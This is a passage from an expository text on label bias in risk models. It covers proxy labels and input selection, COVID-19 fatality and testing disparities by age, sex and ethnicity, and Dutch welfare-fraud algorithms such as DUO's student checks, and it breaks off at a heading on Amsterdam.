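Hospitals and courts often cannot get a better label, and giving the model more information may not compensate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding an input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the true outcome.

Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the existing inputs and Z an extra input. One model predicts Y′ from X alone, and the other makes a prediction Ŷ from both X and Z. With error measured as the average squared distance from the true outcome Y,

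error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms on the right give the improvement in predicting the proxy label, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions have higher values of Y. If they do not, every improvement in predicting the label makes the model worse at predicting the true outcome.

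Suppose Z is a single extra input with a linear effect on the prediction. The model should therefore leave Z out if, among people with the same X, Z's correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. It should also leave Z out if Z affects the prediction but is uncorrelated with the true outcome among these people.

Z does harm whenever the two covariances have opposite signs. The equation implies that it also does harm when both are positive but the covariance with the true outcome is less than half the covariance with the label. But if the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to any input, extra information does no harm and usually helps.

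### Past arrests and neighbourhood

The signs can easily differ when a model uses past arrests to predict future ones. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, and 500 people in each commit an offence in the first year. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 20% in the other. In the second year, half of the first-year offenders and 14% of the other residents commit an offence. The table covers only the people who were not arrested in the first year.

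| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with no arrest in year 1 | 600 | 900 |
| Of these, offended in year 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Offend in year 2 | 120 (20%) | 270 (30%) |
| Police arrest in year 2 | 96 (16%) | 54 (6%) |

Where people live has no effect on whether they offend. But a clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in the heavily policed neighbourhood, because police there would probably have caught an offender. Behaviour and policing both affect past arrests, which makes past arrests a collider. Among people with the same record, heavier policing is therefore associated with less offending.

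A model that uses only past arrests will give all 1,500 people a 10% risk of arrest. If it also uses neighbourhood, it will give 16% to people in the heavily policed area and 6% to the others. These predictions are accurate for arrest, but they rank the two groups in the wrong order for offending, so a court that relied on them would treat the safer group as more dangerous.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the same result for a model in which arrests and behaviour vary continuously. When neighbourhood does not affect behaviour, its covariance with future offending, among people with the same past arrests, is

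−α × γ × δ

where α is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests and δ is the link between past and future behaviour. If all three are 0.4, the covariance is −0.064. Neighbourhood's covariance with future arrests is +0.31, so the signs are opposite and the model should leave neighbourhood out.

### Two case studies

The researchers tried this on records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted a new arrest from age and past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a district with a disproportionately high number of arrests. Nobody knows who committed further offences, so the researchers simulated reoffending under different assumptions.

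Which model predicted offending better depended on what the researchers assumed about people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The model without location was better if those from high-arrest districts offended less than the others, and the model with location was better if they offended substantially more. The study does not establish which assumption is true of the county.

The second case used a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted cost. One used all 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

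At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. By contrast, in the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, adding race improved predictions of a more reliable outcome. The smaller model's results show that developers who have to use a cost label can reduce its harm by choosing inputs carefully. They do not show which inputs caused the harm, because the researchers removed past costs and all the demographic inputs together.

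### Why the records cannot settle it

An analyst can calculate how an input relates to the label, but not how it relates to the true outcome, which is missing from the data. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the records contain only arrests. Police might instead be catching half of all offenders in both places. The same second-year arrests would then mean that 32% of people without a record in the heavily policed neighbourhood offended, compared with 12% in the other. In that case, neighbourhood would be a useful input.

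Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for at least a small sample. A survey of offending, for example, might be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two models. If developers can't measure the true outcome at all, they can simulate a range of plausible outcomes, as in the felony study, and see whether the choice of inputs changes. Both approaches require them to think about how the records came about, which many people assume is necessary only for causal questions.

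### Testing what a score predicts

Analysts may be able to detect some faults without data on the true outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a score predicts its intended target better than it predicts something it should not. The analyst names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target, such as grades for success at law school, and one unacceptable outcome, such as race. The test then has three steps.

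1. Convert the score into a separate set of probabilities for each outcome, using data set aside for this purpose.
2. Calculate a penalty for each person and outcome, which is larger the less probability the model gave to what was actually true.
3. Test whether the penalties for the unacceptable outcome tend to be higher than those for the acceptable ones.

If they are, the score passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply be too small.

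Coston applied the test to a model that used an entrance exam and undergraduate grades to predict first-year law school grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A version trained to hide race also failed.

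The 91% is less striking given that 93% of the students in the data were white. A model that used no information about individual students and gave each a 93% chance of being white would have a penalty of only 0.07 for each white student. Its penalty for predicting whether a student's grades were above the median would be 0.69, because it would give every student a 50% chance. It would therefore predict race better than grades for 93% of students. The actual model also failed when the unacceptable outcome was a high family income, which about 8% of students had, even though its score was barely better than chance at identifying them (AUC 0.54).

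AUC is better evidence here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar. The concern about race is therefore justified, but when a test fails, an analyst should check how rare the unacceptable outcome is.

Coston also tested the reoffending tool COMPAS, with re-arrest as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS failed clearly when the unacceptable outcome was being under 25 and narrowly when it was race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a pass would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because the test does not check how well arrests measure crime.

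### Choosing inputs with a rubric

Developers can learn from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' condition that some inputs do harm, but not how to find them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes starting from a rubric, a list of what experts think should count, and leaving out everything else.

The researchers studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average amount from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

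They first trained models on embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. To measure bias, they changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and compared the predicted scores. If the label bias depends only on gender, the advantage of appearing male is

advantage = advantage under unbiased labels + 2b × change in the model's estimate that the applicant is male

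Changing the signs of gender moved this estimate by 91 percentage points. With unbiased labels, appearing male lowered the predicted score by 0.67 points. With b at 1, the formula therefore gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points (−0.67 + 2 × 0.91) for the same application. With b at 2.5, the top 20% included almost no women.

Hiding names, pronouns and similar clues did not solve the problem, because a model could still predict gender from the remaining text with an AUC of 0.81. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias but penalised women unfairly, because the original model's preference for women seems to have made up for relevant information that the embeddings missed.

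Language models scored every application on the rubric's 396 measures, which included grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendation letters. At every level of b, the model trained on these measures showed almost no gender bias. It also selected more women than any of the alternatives, and the applicants it selected had higher true scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the true ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result would suggest.

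The experiment favoured the rubric in two ways. The researchers developed the rubric with staff from the programme whose scores served as the truth, so it probably covered most of what determined those scores. The artificial bias also depended only on gender, which the rubric left out. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that real bias can affect the weight a model gives to a legitimate measure. For example, if women do more public service and past assessors undervalued women, a model may learn to undervalue public service.

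A rubric for the care programme would have the same problem. Even if it excluded past spending and listed only illnesses, a model trained on cost would still give little weight to an undertreated illness that is common among Black patients.

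## 2020–2022: sex, ethnicity and COVID-19

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, governments and hospitals had to decide whom to protect first. They had little data except counts of positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths. These counts differed by sex and ethnicity, but so did age, occupation and access to testing.

### Age and the case fatality rate

The case fatality rate is the share of people with a confirmed infection who die. China reported a rate of 2.3% among 44,672 cases in February 2020, and Italy reported 4.4% among 8,026 cases in early March. Yet *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) shows that Italy had the lower rate in every age group from ten upwards. The table combines the paper's figures for people under 60.

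| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 40% | 69% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18% | 19% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22% | 9% |
| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19% | 3% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | | |

This is Simpson's paradox, as in the Berkeley admissions figures. Italy's overall rate was higher because about 40% of its patients were over 70, compared with 12% of China's.

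The researchers treated age as a mediator between country and death. The direct effect was a fall of 0.8 percentage points in China's overall death rate if Chinese patients had kept their ages but died at the Italian rate for their age group. The indirect effect was a rise of 3.3 points if they had kept their own death rates for each age group but had the ages of Italian patients. The two effects do not add up to the actual gap of 2.2 points between the countries because having older patients makes more difference at China's higher rates than at Italy's.

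Over the next three weeks, the overall gap grew from 2.2 to 9.5 points, while the indirect effect stayed between 3 and 3.5 points. Age therefore explained the early gap but not its growth. The direct effect became positive in mid-March, around the time of reports that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse.

Age also reversed a comparison by race in the United States. *Race, COVID Mortality, and Simpson’s Paradox* (Mackenzie, 2020) examined government figures from June 2020. White, non-Hispanic people made up 35% of cases with a known race but 50% of deaths, which implies that their case fatality rate was about 1.8 times everyone else's. Mackenzie reports a 40% excess because the article compares white patients with all patients, including white patients.

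| Age | White share of cases | White share of deaths | Other groups' fatality rate relative to white patients' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29.8% | 18.9% | 1.8 times |
| 65–74 | 45.9% | 40.8% | 1.2 times |
| 75–84 | 55.4% | 52.1% | 1.1 times |
| 85 and over | 69.6% | 67.6% | 1.1 times |
| All ages | 35.4% | 49.5% | 0.6 times |

About 9% of white Americans were over 75, compared with 4% of Black and 3% of Hispanic Americans. An official who used the crude rates to hand out a scarce drug would have favoured white patients, although patients of other races were more likely to die at nearly every age.

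Age is a confounder in this comparison because recent immigrants tend to be young, but it is also a mediator because Black Americans die younger on average. Mackenzie treats it as a mediator and still recommends adjusting for it. Otherwise, he argues, the analysis would count dying before 75 as protection from COVID-19.

The data do not justify his conclusion that the adjusted figures are evidence of discrimination. The remaining gap could also come from existing illnesses, or from non-white people getting tested only when they were very sick, which would raise their case fatality rate even if their care was equally good. Race was also missing for 51% of cases and 19% of deaths.

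### Who got a test

A case fatality rate depends on how many mild infections testing finds. Staff on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship in quarantine, carried out 3,063 tests among 3,711 passengers and crew. About half of the 619 infections they found caused no symptoms. Most countries could not test so widely, so their case counts missed many mild infections.

Gibran Hemani and colleagues warned in 2020 that testing could act as a collider. Their example was health workers in Britain, where until late April most tests went to health workers or to people sick enough to need hospital care. Suppose 1,000 health workers and 1,000 other people catch the virus. Health workers are twice as likely to become severely ill, perhaps because they encounter more virus at work. Every infected health worker gets tested, but only 200 of the others do: all 100 with severe symptoms and 100 of the 900 with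 mild ones.

| | Infected people | Severely ill | Tested | Severely ill among the tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 20% |
| Others | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 | 50% |

Judging by the test records, working in health care would appear to protect people from severe illness. There is a similar pattern in real data from eight African countries, where health workers died at a 41% lower rate than other patients after adjustment, among 46,870 confirmed cases, according to *Time to death and risk factors associated with mortality among COVID-19 cases*. Routine testing of health workers could explain the difference, although they may also have got better care.

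Hemani and colleagues then examined COVID-19 testing in UK Biobank, a long-term study of about half a million British volunteers. Only 1,410 of 486,967 participants had a test result on record. The researchers examined 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 were associated with having had a test, including frailty, income and air pollution. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic measure of ancestry, and participants from ethnic minorities were less likely to have had a test. Any of these characteristics could therefore appear to raise or lower the risk of COVID-19 even if it only affected testing. Weighting would not reliably correct this, because UK Biobank lacked data on important reasons for testing, such as symptoms.

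Sundaram, Calzavara and colleagues (2021) measured how much this can affect a comparison between men and women. In *Individual and social determinants of SARS-CoV-2 testing and positivity in Ontario, Canada*, they linked test results from March to June 2020 to health records for 14.7 million people.

| | Had a test | Positive, as a share of those tested | Positive, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
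| Men | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.16% |
| Women | 6.1% | 2.9% | 0.18% |

Sundaram and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, health and neighbourhood, men who took a COVID-19 test had 26% higher odds of a positive result than women who did. The difference disappeared when they compared people who tested positive with the whole population.

They prefer the comparison with the whole population, but it counts everyone without a test as uninfected. If men were undertested, their true infection rate was higher than women's, perhaps by as much as the 26% found among people who were tested. The same problem affects the figures by ethnicity. People in the areas with the most visible-minority residents had 14% lower odds of being tested than people in the areas with the fewest. Their odds of testing positive were 27% higher among people who were tested, but only 9% higher in the whole population.

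### Ethnicity, jobs and housing

Counting deaths across a whole population avoids much of the bias that comes from studying only people who were tested. *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker et al., 2020) linked the medical records of 17.3 million adults in England, tested or not, to 10,926 deaths involving COVID-19 by early May 2020. These included deaths where doctors suspected the disease without a test.

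Hazard ratios compare the rates at which people in two groups die. Compared with white people, Black, South Asian and mixed-ethnicity people had hazard ratios between 1.62 and 1.88 after adjustment for age and sex. Adjusting for deprivation, obesity, smoking and many illnesses lowered the ratios only to between 1.43 and 1.48. Poorer health before the pandemic therefore explains little of the gap.

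A follow-up study suggests that the higher risk was specific to COVID-19. In *Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes*, Bhaskaran, Bacon and colleagues (2021) found that by November 2020, South Asian people had 2.3 times white people's odds of dying from COVID-19, but 22% lower odds of dying from other causes. For Black people, the odds were 2.2 times as high for COVID-19 and 12% lower for other causes. One explanation is that these groups were more likely to catch the virus at work or at home, but the English records did not include people's jobs.

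Two Scottish studies tested this explanation with data from the 2011 census. *Are ethnic inequalities in COVID-19 outcomes mediated by occupation risk?* (Kibuchi, Amele and colleagues, 2025) classified about 2.1 million people aged 30 to 64 by how much their jobs exposed them to infection. It then estimated the ethnic gaps in hospital admissions and deaths that would remain if everyone had the same occupational risk.

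Ethnicity can affect a person's education, which in turn affects both job and health. Analysts who ignore education will attribute some of its effect to jobs, but adding it to an ordinary regression will remove part of the ethnic gap that the study is meant to explain. Kibuchi and colleagues instead weighted people so that workers in risky and safe jobs had a similar mix of education, deprivation, age and ethnicity. The table shows the results relative to White Scottish people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

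| Ethnic group | Hazard ratio | Hazard ratio at equal occupational risk |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 2.02 (1.75–2.29) | 1.75 (1.19–2.31) |
| Black, including African and Caribbean | 1.33 (0.93–1.73) | 1.44 (0.82–2.06) |
| Other | 1.09 (0.85–1.33) | 1.68 (1.10–2.26) |

Jobs may explain some of the gap for South Asian people, but the intervals are so wide that the true share could be large or zero. Kibuchi and colleagues estimate the share at 11.8%, but their stated formula gives about 26% when applied to the hazard ratios in the table, so the published percentages should be treated with caution. For the other two groups, equalising jobs appears to widen the gap. But the study included only 67 Black people with severe COVID-19, and the job data were nine years old when the pandemic began.

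The second study, *Investigating the contribution of socio-economic position to ethnic inequalities* (Amele, Kibuchi and colleagues, 2025), covered 3.3 million people aged 16 and over. South Asian people's hazard ratio fell from 1.69 to 1.55 after adjustment for neighbourhood deprivation. Household size made only a slight difference, although 42% of South Asian people lived in homes of five or more people, compared with 9% of White Scottish people.

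Adjusting for education widened the South Asian gap by about 75%. South Asian people were more likely than White Scottish people to have a degree (40% compared with 23%), so education may have protected them and hidden part of their disadvantage. An analyst who expects every adjustment to shrink a gap could easily mistake such a result for an error.

Even a precise estimate would not show how much of the gap is unjust, because worse protective equipment for ethnic minority staff in the same jobs could cause some of the gap that remains among people at equal occupational risk.

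### Men and women in 61 countries

Early reports from Wuhan and Lombardy suggested that men were dying at up to twice the rate of women. Many researchers looked for a biological cause, such as hormones or the immune system. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Binkytė-Sadauskienė et al., 2021) argued that other differences between men and women could explain the pattern and that policies based on it could discriminate.

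They collected figures from 61 countries as of January 2021 and divided the countries into four groups.

| | More deaths among women | More deaths among men |
|---|---|---|
| More cases among women | 6 countries | 19 countries |
| More cases among men | 1 country (Vietnam) | 35 countries |

Men accounted for more deaths in 54 of the 61 countries, but in Vietnam only 59 men died for every 100 women. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that women there may have been vulnerable because many work in the garment industry, where they can lose their jobs and access to health care or develop lung disease from cotton dust.

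They then compared deaths with smoking rates. In the six countries with more cases and deaths among women than men, men and women smoked at fairly similar rates. In the 35 countries where men had more of both, the gap between their smoking rates was often much larger. Smoking damages the lungs, so it could be a mediator between sex and death.

Such a comparison is weak evidence about individuals. Countries where few women smoke may also differ from others in women's jobs, women's access to tests and how officials count deaths. The counts were also not adjusted for age. Women live longer, so a country with many very old women can record more female deaths even if men are at greater risk at every age. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say that firm conclusions require data on age and on testing by sex.

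### Three reasons for the same gap

To show why the cause of a difference between the sexes matters, the researchers imagine a health service that gives men priority for care because it has recorded more male than female COVID-19 patients. The service knows each person's sex but not why the numbers differ. The researchers consider three possible reasons. They call these confounders, but each is better described as a mediator between sex and illness.

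In the first scenario, men catch the virus more often because more of them work outside the home. Suppose 200 men and 100 women become infected, and 10% of each group need hospital care. The hospital will see 20 men and 10 women, but an infected woman is in as much danger as an infected man, so giving men priority for treatment would be unfair to infected women. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues would, however, accept men receiving more free masks if the masks went to everyone who works outside the home.

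The researchers also count vaccines as priority care, and for vaccines the first scenario is less clear. A vaccine helps people who are likely to catch the virus, so exposure is a good reason to offer it. Using sex as a stand-in for exposure would be unfair because it would pass over women who go out to work.

In the second scenario, men are at greater risk because more of them smoke. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 men and 10% of 1,000 women smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers become severely ill.

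| | People | Expected severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Male smokers | 400 | 40 |
| Other men | 600 | 12 |
| Female smokers | 100 | 10 |
| Other women | 900 | 18 |

If the service gives all 1,000 priority places to men, it will reach 52 of the 80 people who become severely ill, but it will turn away 100 female smokers, whose risk is 10%, while serving 600 men whose risk is 2%. If it instead gives places to all 500 smokers and to 500 other people at random, it will reach 60 of the 80. Men will still get about 600 of the places because more of them smoke. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues consider that acceptable and treat smoking as a resolving variable.

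In the third scenario, female hormones protect women. If they protected every woman equally, sex would be as good a guide to need as the hormones themselves. Giving men priority would then match care to need, and treating both sexes the same would harm men. But equal protection is unlikely, because women's oestrogen levels fall sharply after menopause, and most deaths from COVID-19 occurred among old people. The role of male hormones is also unclear from the studies that Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues reviewed. Men with low testosterone tended to become sicker, but severe illness may itself lower testosterone.

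### Whether men were more vulnerable

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that women's lower vulnerability "is not really well justified". They write that none of the eight studies in their summary found a statistically significant difference between the sexes, yet they mark two of the eight as significant. Larger studies also contradict their conclusion.

In the English data, men's hazard ratio for death compared with women was 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 1.65) after Williamson and colleagues adjusted for age, smoking, obesity, deprivation, ethnicity and existing illnesses. Smoking is a particularly unlikely explanation for this gap. Current smokers had a hazard ratio of 0.89 in the full model, but that model adjusted for lung disease, through which smoking causes much of its harm. When the model adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the hazard ratio for current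 smokers was 1.07. If current smoking raises the risk of death by 7%, it would account for a gap of only 7%, rather than 59%, even if every man smoked and no woman did.

Selection can also bias estimates of the effect of smoking. Hemani and colleagues considered a report in which only 5% of patients smoked, compared with 27% of the general population, which seemed to show that smoking prevented COVID-19. They found that 40% of the selection patterns in a simple model would make smokers' odds of infection appear at least doubled or halved even if smoking had no effect. The English study included people who had never had a test, so this kind of selection should affect it less.

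Exposure is harder to rule out, because the English hazard ratios combine the risk of catching the virus with the risk of dying from it. For exposure to explain the whole gap, men would have to catch the virus about 59% more often than women. Ontario's figures suggest a difference of between 0% and 26%, although infection patterns in England may have differed.

Comparisons among patients also found a higher risk of death in men. In *Characteristics and outcomes of an international cohort of 600 000 hospitalized patients*, men died at a 23% higher rate than women of the same age. Among the confirmed cases in the African study, the difference was 54%. Differences in who reached hospital or got a test could have biased both figures, and errors in pulse oximeters may also have affected who was admitted. But the studies have different weaknesses, and men had the higher risk in all of them.

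Researchers at Harvard's GenderSci Lab were more sceptical of biological explanations. Danielsen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sex disparities in COVID-19 outcomes in the United States*, followed weekly figures from US states between April 2020 and May 2021. Averaged across states, men's death rate was between 1% and 30% higher than women's, depending on the week. It was higher every week in Texas but lower in 22 weeks in Connecticut. A fixed biological difference could not by itself produce so much variation.

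However, these were crude rates, because only four states published deaths by both sex and age. In England, the crude death rate from COVID-19 in Bhaskaran and colleagues' data was 24% higher for men than for women by November 2020, well below the adjusted figure of 59% from the first months of the pandemic. The two studies differ in period and method, but the most likely reason for the difference is that women outnumber men among the very old. A modest crude gap in the United States could also hide a larger gap between men and women of the same age.

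Nursing homes may account for some of the variation between states. Their residents, roughly 70% of whom were women, made up less than 1% of the US population but about 34% of COVID-19 deaths. States that missed deaths in these homes would have overstated men's share. Danielsen and colleagues note that Massachusetts and Connecticut, which reported such deaths more fully, had smaller gaps between men and women. But a state with severe outbreaks in nursing homes would also have a smaller crude gap, even if men and women of the same age were not at equal risk.

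The GenderSci researchers also suggest that the sex difference in COVID-19 deaths may simply have reflected men's higher death rate from all causes. This explains only part of the difference, because men made up 55% of deaths from COVID-19 in England and 50% of deaths from other causes. The evidence therefore supports a real excess risk for men that varied with circumstances, but it does not establish how much of it came from biology, existing illness or behaviour. Danielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not rule out a biological cause.

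### A checklist of biases

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also compiled a "Bias Catalog for Pandemics" to help researchers find such problems before officials act on their results. They started with 50 biases from an existing Oxford catalogue and kept 38 that could affect research on sex and COVID-19. They sorted these into six families, such as sampling and diagnostic biases, and added examples and preventive steps. They labelled each bias "must test" or "should test" based on how common and harmful it is, how early it enters the data and how easy it is to check.

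They recommend testing for at least one bias from each family and publishing a list of which biases were tested, corrected or left unexamined. They also advise collecting data on possible confounders and choosing a definition of fairness that suits the decision. Demographic parity, for example, would be a poor choice for medical care if one group were sicker.

The checklist can help researchers notice problems they might overlook, but it does not measure how large a bias is. Its priorities are also debatable. It lists confounding and selection bias as "must test", but ascertainment bias, which includes monitoring one group more closely than another, only as "should test". In Ontario, unequal testing was enough to change whether men appeared more likely than women to be infected.

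### Rules that institutions used

The policy of giving men priority was hypothetical, but institutions used other flawed measures to allocate money, vaccines and protection. In spring 2020, the US health department divided $50 billion in relief among hospitals and other providers, roughly in proportion to their 2018 patient revenue. Revenue is a poor proxy for need, for much the same reason as cost was in the care-management algorithm. If two hospitals treat the same number of COVID-19 patients but one has twice the revenue because its patients have better insurance, it gets twice the money. Pragya Kakani and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2020 that among US counties with the same level of relief funding, those with larger Black populations had more COVID-19 and more chronic illness.

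Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to allocate its first 5,000 vaccine doses in December 2020. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, doctors in training who often treated COVID-19 patients, were on the initial list. The formula gave weight to age and to infection rates in a person's job and workplace. Residents were young, and because they moved between departments, they had no fixed workplace the formula could use to estimate their exposure. Stanford apologised and changed its plan. The error resembles the first scenario because the formula lacked a good measure of who would encounter the virus, although the error did not depend on race or sex.

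England used both sex and ethnicity to decide whom to advise to shield, or stay at home and avoid all face-to-face contact. At first, the government based this advice on particular medical conditions. Williamson and colleagues confirmed that most of these conditions were associated with a higher risk of death, but also suggested considering ethnic minorities in the guidelines. In February 2021, the National Health Service added about 1.7 million people to the shielding list using QCovid, a risk model developed by a University of Oxford-led team. The people added who had not yet had a vaccine also received priority for vaccination.

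QCovid combines age, ethnicity, weight, neighbourhood deprivation and medical conditions, with separate equations for men and women. It avoids the main fault of a rule based on sex alone, because a woman with several serious illnesses can have a higher score than a healthy man of the same age. But it predicts the chance of both catching the virus and dying from it, and its developers fitted it to data from the first wave. If a group had a high death rate in that wave because its members worked in crowded places, the model could keep giving them high scores after their exposure changed.

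## 2021 onward: fraud-risk models in welfare offices

Welfare fraud is a much less clear outcome for a model to predict than death, because it depends on what a claimant knew and intended. Several governments have nevertheless used past investigations to build models that rank claimants by fraud risk, and the best-documented cases are Dutch.

### What an investigation records

Past investigations are poor labels for fraud. Officials chose whom to investigate, so the labels are selective, as arrests are. Investigators may also find that a claim is incorrect without learning why, and an honest mistake then gets the same label as a lie. Poverty and difficulty with the language can make both mistakes and investigations more likely. People with irregular work have more income changes to report, and people who read the language poorly may misunderstand a form and then seem evasive in an interview.

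Suppose 3% of claimants commit fraud whether or not they are fluent in the language, but those who are not fluent make more mistakes and officials check them more often.

| | Fluent | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Commit fraud | 30 | 30 |
| Make an honest mistake | 40 | 120 |
| Claimants whom officials check | 100 | 300 |
| Incorrect claims found | 7 | 45 |
| Of these, fraud | 3 | 9 |

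The records contain more than six times as many incorrect claims from people who are not fluent as from people who are. Per check, the rate is only about twice as high, at 15% compared with 7%. Honest mistakes account for all of the remaining difference.

Rotterdam used a model between 2017 and 2021 to rank every benefit recipient in the city, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year on average, according to the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. Its article *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the model took account of people's clothing and fluency in Dutch. Such inputs can stand in for ethnicity. A minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that indirect clues like these are harder to recognise than a protected attribute itself.

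A simple rule can have the same fault. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with no income. The government automatically checked applicants' bank accounts for, among other things, any deposit. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) points out that a deposit could be a loan or money for someone else. A person who borrowed to buy food could therefore appear to have an income. In January 2025 the High Court struck down regulations including those that authorised these checks, and the government appealed.

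### The childcare-benefits scandal

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) attributes the heavier burden on parents of non-Dutch origin to the tax authority's approach to fraud, which involved officials' decisions as well as the algorithm.

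The scandal prompted DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, to examine its risk profile in 2019. The profile did not use nationality or ethnicity, so DUO concluded that it did not discriminate directly. Nobody seems to have considered indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. DUO had hired Algorithm Audit after journalists reported that nearly all the students who fought DUO's accusations through lawyers had a migration background.

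### How DUO chose students for home visits

Dutch students could get a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a simple formula to look for students who claimed this grant but lived with their parents. The formula scored each student from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational students, younger students and students registered close to their parents. Staff then worked down the list of scores and chose whom to check.

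Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) tracks the 248,650 students who had the grant in February 2014. About 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table compares this group with students of Dutch origin.

| Step | Likelihood relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The formula rated the student high-risk | 2.0 times |
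| Staff chose the student for a check | 6.2 times |
| Inspectors visited and found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The formula's bias came from education and distance. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13% of those at university. They were also much more common among students registered within a kilometre of their parents than among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset the bias, because the formula gave older students fewer points and students with a non-European background were older on average.

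Staff then widened the gap. Among students the formula rated high-risk, they were 5.5 times as likely to choose one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. The auditors found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and suggested that the work instructions may have been responsible. The instructions exempted student houses from visits and directed staff towards students who lived near their parents, although the formula had already taken that distance into account. Students registered in their parents' postcode had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

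Names may have mattered too. An official inquiry quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* found that DUO knew by 2010 that its staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name".

An audit of the formula alone could have missed the disparity in checks. In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, partly because DUO often lacked their parents' addresses and put them in an "unknown" category. Staff still chose them for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

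### What the visits could prove

The 2014 ratios also imply that checks on students with a non-European background were about half as likely to end with no misuse found (3.0 ÷ 6.2). If the inspectors' findings were reliable, Gary Becker's outcome test could suggest that these students cheated more often and that DUO should have checked even more of them. However, Erasmus Magazine reports that interviews with neighbours were vague and that DUO itself had noticed "a certain bias" in inspectors' reports.

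Algorithm Audit concludes that it cannot be determined from the data whether misuse was more common among students with a non-European background or students of Dutch origin. It attributes the large number of recorded cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. Even if every check had been equally likely to reveal misuse, these students would have been recorded for misuse 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

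The consultancy PwC concluded that DUO's system had led to indirect discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The government apologised in 2024, and the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken privacy law, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports. According to a timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and in November the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

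### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

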